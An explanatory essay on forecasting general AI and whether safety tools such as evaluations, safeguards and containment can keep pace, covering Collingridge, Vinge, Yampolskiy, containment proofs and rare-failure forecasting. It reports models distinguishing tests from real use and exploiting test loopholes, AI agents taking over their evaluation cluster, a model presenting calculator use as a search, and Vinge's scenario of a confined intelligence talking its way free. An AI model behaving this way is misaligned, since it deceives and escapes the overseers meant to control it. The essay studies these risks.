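# Predicting the consequences of general AI, and whether safety tools can keep pace

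## The two questions and why they depend on each other

General AI, or AGI, means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Two questions about it keep coming up together. One is how well anyone can predict when such systems will arrive, what they will do and what they will change. The other is whether the tools meant to keep them safe can be ready before the systems are. *‘You should freak out’* (2026), an Irish Times column about EU regulators, reports that safety researchers fear AI may become dangerous, and good at getting around its guardrails, before anyone has properly developed ways to keep it in check. Experts disagree about whether human extinction is a plausible outcome.

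Writers define general AI differently, so a forecast means little until one knows which definition it uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves for later the new risks from superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, instead covers "general-purpose AI", which is any model or system that can do a wide variety of tasks. Today's chatbots meet that definition whether or not they match people at most mental work.

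Safety tools are the methods people use to make an AI system safe, inspect it, test it, limit it or contain it. The main kinds are these:

- Alignment methods aim to get a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.
- Interpretability methods help researchers work out what happens inside a model from its internal computations.
- Evaluations test what a model can do, or how it tends to behave.
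- Safeguards make it harder for users to get harmful help from a model, for example through training to refuse, filters on its outputs, or rules that give risky abilities only to vetted customers.
- Containment limits what the system itself can reach and do, in case alignment has failed.

A tool keeps pace with a system if it exists, works on that system, and is in use by the time the system could do the harm in question. "Unlearning", the removal of a dangerous ability from a trained model, barely existed as a usable tool in 2025, and Shah and colleagues describe it as technically elusive so far. Testing before release does exist, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A safeguard that works well can also be missing where it is needed. Once a developer publishes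 a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

When he presented the international report he chaired, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). He meant using safeguards as well as inventing them.

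### What ties forecasts to tools

People have to foresee a danger before they can design a tool against it. In the process Shah and colleagues describe for misuse, researchers start with a threat model, a description of who might cause severe harm with an AI system and by what route. They work out which capabilities that route requires and set a threshold at which misuse becomes possible. They then build test tasks that stand in for those capabilities, forecast when models will cross the threshold, and prepare mitigations on that schedule. Nobody tests for a route that the threat model leaves out, and if the forecast puts the crossing two years too late, the safeguard may well be just as late.

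Forecasts also affect which tools get built. The DeepMind team find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made of mitigations that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They grant that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they are not sure these will be ready in time. A developer who expected general AI in 2060 would presumably choose differently.

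They also rely on a forecast that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power rise only gradually. This lets them plan for the next several increases in scale and postpone planning for later ones, but if the forecast is wrong, they will have prepared for the wrong system.

Predicting harm also depends on knowing how well safety tools work, because the harm a system causes depends partly on the protections around it. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. To predict the harm from those models, one would need to know both how capable they were and how well the safeguards would hold.

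Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, November 2026). Quoting that figure without the condition would misstate it. He hopes for better odds, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, and he argues that developers should probably slow down now.

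A warning can lead people to build the tool that prevents the harm, which then makes the warning look mistaken. Predicted harms that never happened are therefore weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong. Forecasting and safety work also both rely on evaluations. Developers use them to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and forecasters extrapolate trends from the same kind of results. If a model behaves differently under test, both the safeguard decisions and the forecasts can be wrong.

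### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change the technology to avoid them. These conditions correspond fairly closely to the questions about forecasts and tools.

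The dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they usually know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee the later trouble with air pollution or lead in petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, decades later, change had become very hard.

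Collingridge argued that mature technologies are hard to change because of interdependence. To change one, people have to change many others that have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and relied instead on what he called corrigibility. He argued that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct at little expense. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some estimate of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. On this view, Collingridge's remedy still depends on prediction.

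In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They point to other remedies in that work, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, which people can have before they understand the particular technology. This weakens Croy's objection but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to judge which earlier decisions are similar enough. Croy's own modest answer, that prediction comes in degrees, seems right. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and people can investigate how much they can foresee in a given case.

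The evidence dilemma is a more recent idea, and its two main statements differ a little. Bengio and colleagues, writing for policymakers, say that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may lock in useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Shah and colleagues take a developer's perspective and consider only harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. For these, research and preparation have to come before clear evidence of the capabilities behind the risk, because the harm would be too severe to let happen before deciding what to do. They therefore act early, but only on risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and defer more speculative ones. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations and leave readers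 to decide whether to act early.

The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in what can go wrong when people wait and when they act early. In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait lose the ability to change the technology, whereas in the evidence dilemma they may suffer the harm before they have proof, even if the system stays as easy to change as it was on the day of its release. Collingridge considers early action easy, with only the knowledge missing, but Bengio and colleagues worry that an early measure may itself become entrenched and do damage.

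AI also changes faster than the car did. The car went from easy to change to hard to change once, over decades, whereas a new AI model can raise the question again before anyone has finished studying the last one. The international report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By November 2026, Christiano was describing an incident, known as the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. He argued that it unfolded in almost the same way as a takeover attempt would. The agents lacked the ambition to take over fully, by his account, so the incident does not refute the report's conclusion, but it does show how quickly an assessment of "current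 systems" can go out of date.

Both dilemmas can hold at once. Technology companies and chipmakers are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and according to The Irish Times, a sizeable part of the world economy now has a stake in the outcome. This is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge feared, and it is growing while the evidence is still incomplete.

### Early statements of the problem

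In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people's understanding of their machines must develop in step with the machines' performance to ward off disaster. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but warned that this understanding may come too late. Machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand how a machine performed a task until long after it has finished, when criticism no longer has any effect.

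Wiener's working example was checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics those people had not foreseen. He also saw that an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In an early statement of the alignment problem, Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

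I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the argument for why the pace might suddenly increase. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, reports that he described the mechanism in 1959. It also includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good's argument took its familiar form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

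Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition matters because, under this plan, people would get the method of control from the system they need to control.

The AGI-Impacts conference, held in Oxford in December 2012, addressed prediction and control together. Its call for papers invited work on how best to predict the impact of intelligent machines and on which methods could ensure that advanced AI would be safe and predictable. The submissions focused so heavily on risk that the philosopher Vincent Müller, who edited the resulting journal issue, dropped "impacts" from its title.

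In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) called it "rather formidable" to identify the risks of general AI, let alone control them, before knowing what form it would take. Nobody knew when AI might go from fairly good to human-level, or whether the change would be slow enough to prepare for. The usual proposals for control assumed an agent with goals, but general AI might not be one. Müller wondered whether rigorous work was possible, and feared that the field's efforts might look more like theological speculation than science.

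Part of that doubt has since weakened. Shah and colleagues can plan for a known kind of system, large models that learn from data by gradient descent (many small corrections to their weights), and they can test their plans on existing models. They are still "highly uncertain" about timing.

### Three things to predict

People who disagree about whether AI is predictable are often talking about different things. They may mean how a system will behave in a given situation, what systems will be able to do and by when, or how society will change once people use them. Safety tools depend on all three, because the arrival date of new capabilities sets the deadline for building the tools, a system's behaviour affects whether a tool will work on it, and the effects on society determine which harms most need a tool.

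Being able to make one kind of prediction does not mean being able to make the others. The checkers programmers knew that their machine could win but could not foresee how it would play. Wiener argued confidently that learning machines would surprise their makers, but when friends told him that a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years, he declined to make any such prediction. A motorist in 1908 knew well enough what a car could do, but he could infer little from that about how cars would change cities.

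The same gap exists for current AI. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Economists can all see what current systems do, but they disagree about the effect on jobs. Some expect new work to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages significantly. The early evidence in their report was inconclusive, showing no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

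## Predicting the behaviour of a system more capable than its predictors

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that nobody can foresee what follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called a point "where our models must be discarded". People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. By analogy, he argued, machines that ran such trials much faster still would leave people roughly where animals are now. Vinge added that writers of "hard" science fiction, whose job is to extrapolate technology, had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

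Vinge did not stick to this himself. In the same essay he predicted that a superhuman intelligence would speed up technical progress, and that nobody could keep one confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He was confident that, over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, though he couldn't say what the advice would be.

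As a program becomes more capable, people grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this pattern explicit in 2008. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page he helped write for the AI alignment website Arbital, names the idea after Vinge.

The page's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer has no idea which it will choose, the observer can give each move a 5% chance and be well calibrated. Over 40 such turns, the chance of naming every move correctly is one in 20<sup>40</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>52</sup>. Yet if the observer is an ordinary player facing Deep Blue, they can be almost certain that it will win.

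A hypothetical second opponent, "RandomBlue", draws each move at random from the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The observer's forecasts for any single turn are the same for both programs, but the forecasts for the game are very different. If RandomBlue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, and the observer should expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes such a move, the observer should expect to lose sooner, because the program rated it above the alternatives, so the move probably has a strength the observer missed.

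Some predictions about Deep Blue don't depend on its skill or its aims. It can't move a rook diagonally, and no player can escape from checkmate. In a very simple, closed game, such limits settle the result. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

One can predict a system's actions, its outcomes or its limits, and greater intelligence makes only the actions clearly harder to predict. Predicting outcomes also requires knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal was to win because they had built it to win. For most real tasks, people know a system's goal only vaguely, if at all, so confidence that the system will succeed does little to help them predict the outcome.

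### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the point about actions into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is only a few sentences long:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
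2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 2 is fine for chess, since a player who foresees Deep Blue's moves can simply play them. Step 3 is much weaker.

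Yampolskiy's proof does not account for the tools that predictors can use. By contrast, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A mediocre player with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer could predict every move (assuming the program uses no randomness) without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the player and the computer together are as good as the program, so nothing less capable has predicted it. That seems right, but then the proof only limits people working unaided. Developers have copies of their systems and can learn what a system will do by running a copy somewhere harmless, provided that it behaves the same way under test.

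Checking an answer is also often easier than inventing one. Many people can follow a mathematical proof that they could not have found. Suppose a system must choose the strongest of five bridge designs, and engineers can calculate the strength of each. They can predict its choice even if they could not have drawn any of the designs. This only works when there are few options and people can judge them. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital page on the case where it fails, called "strong cognitive uncontainability". In that case, the system uses facts that people don't know, and they wouldn't recognise its winning strategy in advance.

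According to the same Arbital page, an AI less competent than people overall might still surprise them by searching among strategies that people handle badly. This casts doubt on Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted. He gives no measurements to support the rule.

Even if step 3 is correct, the contradiction arises only when a person can predict all of the system's decisions, so the proof rules out complete prediction but not partial prediction. Someone could foresee 95% of a grandmaster's moves, mostly forced replies and obvious recaptures, and still be a weaker player because they miss the few moves that win the game. Yampolskiy concedes much of this, writing that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that people can make some predictions about the systems they design.

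Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever. This doesn't follow from the proof, though it may be true for more ordinary reasons, such as hardware faults and mistaken assumptions. A guarantee of safety is a prediction about outcomes or limits, which doesn't always require predicting each action. If a program can do nothing except display chess moves, we can know that it won't synthesise a pathogen without knowing which moves it will display. Yampolskiy's argument counts against safety tools that depend on anticipating each action, such as a list of forbidden acts, but has less force against tools that restrict what a system can reach.

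### The halting problem and containment

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use computability theory, the study of what any computer program could work out in principle, to argue against guarantees about outcomes. They generously assume that people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Somebody must still work out whether a program, *R*, will harm people when it runs on an input, *D*, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Containment then needs two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if the run would harm people. Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

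Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a working Harm function would be such a procedure:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation from the world and then, if *T* ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
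3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
4. Anyone with a Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* halts.
5. No procedure can do that for every *T* and *I*, so no Harm function can be right about every program and input.

To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that the machine could run any program, that the state of the world could include any program's input, and that the machine could take at least one harmful action.

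The proof about the Harm function is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent, since HaltHarm could be a ten-line script. The same reasoning shows that no general test for harmful phone apps can be perfect, yet people use their phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

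The main reply is that undecidability only rules out a single method that is right about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written so that others could check it. The problem also becomes solvable if Control no longer has to let every harmless program run. A stricter checker could block any program that contains a harmful routine, unless it finds a proof that the routine will never run. It would block HaltHarm without working out whether *T* halts, but it would also block some harmless programs, which makes this approach less useful.

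An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard the problem is now partly supports the reply. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and at the time of their paper, about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used a computer-checked proof to resolve them and confirm the leading candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. The proof does not provide a general method, and machines with six states look far harder.

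Alfonseca and colleagues expect some readers to propose formal verification, the field that proves programs correct. They object that its techniques work only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors, a fully general programming language and the whole world as its input. This is a serious engineering claim, though the theorem doesn't establish it. Verification also requires an exact statement of what to prove. Nobody has an exact definition of "harm to people", although the argument assumes one.

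A more modest plan is to verify the parts around the system. For example, engineers might prove that a gateway passes only messages of a certain form. The gateway can be a small, purpose-built program, however complicated the system behind it is. But such a proof would not cover what people do after reading a permitted message, so it would not rule out an escape like that of Vinge's prisoners, who got out by giving advice.

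### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers test present language models for safety rather than proving them safe, and the tests use far fewer prompts than the models receive in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates the problem with prompts that make a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. If one prompt in a hundred million does this, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred.

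*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occur. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so the method estimates each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 counts as a pass in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

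They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as *p* rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at the high end the logarithm of this fraction often follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query among *n*, they look for the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, which means setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving:

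$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(They print this last step with the sign of *b* reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum give the form shown here.) Converting back gives the probability, $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

As a made-up example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>-8</sup>, and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>-4</sup>. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will reach about 10<sup>-2</sup> and the worst of 100,000 about 10<sup>-1</sup>. A developer whose test found nothing worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance should then expect 100,000 queries from real users to include one that elicits the behaviour about one time in ten.

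Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line.

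They also forecast whether some system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, the cases where a developer would most want a forecast. The simpler method did modestly worse on those questions, with an error of 0.18.

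All of this assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say this may fail, since attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so nobody has checked whether the trend holds for billions of queries.

### Extensions and disputes in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail even when test and use do come from the same distribution. They took real user prompts marked as toxic, split them at random, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They break the error (forecast minus actual) into three main parts:

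$$\text{error} \approx T + C - G$$

*T* is noise from which queries happen to land in the test, and it usually pushes the forecast too high. *C* appears when the true tail is curved, and it can push the forecast either way. *G* appears when some kind of prompt is too rare to turn up in the test but common enough to turn up in deployment, and it makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for each substance with a single instruction to one model, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users. That would make *G* smaller, which may explain why their forecasts mostly erred on the high side.

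No forecaster can recover information that the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead, until its riskiest scores follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. However, they had set up the game so that the original forecast would usually fail, and they trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They also warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

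The shape of the tail is hard to measure too. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of a small model's output with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the estimated heaviness of the two tails differed by 0.28, nearly three times the threshold Zhou had set for a real difference. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou also found that an apparently heavy tail was an artefact of a toxicity score that cannot exceed 1. After correction, the tails of four open models looked light, which gives some support to Jones and colleagues' choice of curve, at least for toxicity.

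Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampling harmful answers from it, and reweighting them by how likely the original model was to give them. This method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for one query at a time. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

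In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts with the worst results, generate variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and half the prompts left after three stages exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

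In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made their test resemble real use by building it from users' past conversations with one model. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had the next model write a new one. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

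The rates themselves were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which occurred in 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than the predicted 1.7. This error arose mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. They also don't claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, the situation that worried Vinge.

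### What remains predictable

Physical law gives the firmest predictions about systems far more capable than present ones. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's argument that people can at least rule out futures that physics forbids. He also quotes an Arbital page, which argues that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand why they hold. The same page gives the counterargument that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, and that today's people may be just as wrong about what is possible. This is a weak reason to expect faster-than-light travel, but a better reason to expect surprises in human psychology, which people understand much less well. A prediction that a system can't talk its guards into releasing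 it is therefore much less reliable than one about chemistry.

Knowing a system's goals helps people predict what it will bring about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that superintelligent systems would arrange the world to suit their values, so people could forecast a good deal by asking what values the systems' creators were likely to have. This assumes that alignment succeeds. When nobody knows the goals, people can still make the weaker prediction that a capable system will probably try to acquire energy and materials, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence.

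A system's overall behaviour can also be predictable when its details are not. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details can be worked out only by simulating every step. Some of these processes still follow simpler, predictable rules at a larger scale.

However capable a system is, it needs processors, electricity and time, and a fixed amount of hardware can run only so many copies of it at a given speed. The limits set by physics are too loose to protect anyone. Bostrom's example of a safe prediction was that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Limits that developers impose, such as a fixed computing budget or a closed network, can be tight enough to prevent harm, but predictions based on them are reliable only while the limits hold, and they failed in the Hugging Face hack.

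## Forecasting capabilities and the arrival of general AI

Computing power is the easiest part of AI progress to forecast, because it has grown steadily for more than a decade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computing. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The report leaves open whether this growth will bring slow, steady or explosive gains in AI capabilities.

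### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the compute, data and parameters that went into training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential examples for language models in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted what became the best-known version:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

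The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

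Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about 100 times the compute, the loss falls to about 1.81. This means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. (Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, later found that these constants fit the original data poorly. Their corrected ones give a somewhat smaller improvement.)

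Formulas that predict a model's loss from its training compute can work over a long range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But nobody can tell from a fall of 0.13 in the loss whether a model will be able to do arithmetic or break into a computer network.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes this gap between predictable loss and unpredictable skills. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The paper argues that the gap complicates safety, because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, while unpredictable skills make it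 hard to foresee the harm those models could do.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The papers that began this dispute studied models that are now several generations old. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples.

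Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap. A test that gave credit for each digit would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, used one of two scoring methods with no partial credit.

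This explains many of the jumps, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. Someone who wants to know when a model could write working attack code cares about the all-or-nothing score, because code that is nearly right may do nothing. To forecast that score from smooth ones, they have to know in advance which smaller skills matter and how they combine. Schaeffer and colleagues offered some practical help by showing that, with enough test questions, they could detect small models succeeding at rates slightly above zero. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures also relies on measuring very small probabilities.

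Later work has not made individual skills reliably predictable. In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group found that a model's score on multiple-choice tests depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. A scaling law for overall loss does not predict that split. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published results and found that only 39% of tasks followed a smooth, predictable trend. Genewein and colleagues are more positive, calling scaling laws highly predictive of improvements over a limited range, though they also cite cases where simple laws fail.

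They see more promise in "benchmark stitching", which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI introduced in 2025. (A benchmark is a standard test of AI ability.) The method assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, so that the gaps between them best explain all the scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models even if they never took the same test. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives forecasters a long trend to extend, but it measures general ability, so developers can't use it to predict which dangerous skill will come next.

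### How METR measures time horizons

Most forecasts of AI's practical abilities now start from another measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that it was needed because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, and researchers can't compare scores on its harder replacement with scores on the old one. METR put tasks from several benchmarks on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them.

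The method has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours. The original study joined three sets. One had 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems that give an expert a full day's work.
2. Skilled people try the tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. As emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times.
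3. Models try the same tasks and fail only if they submit a wrong answer.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length.
5. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

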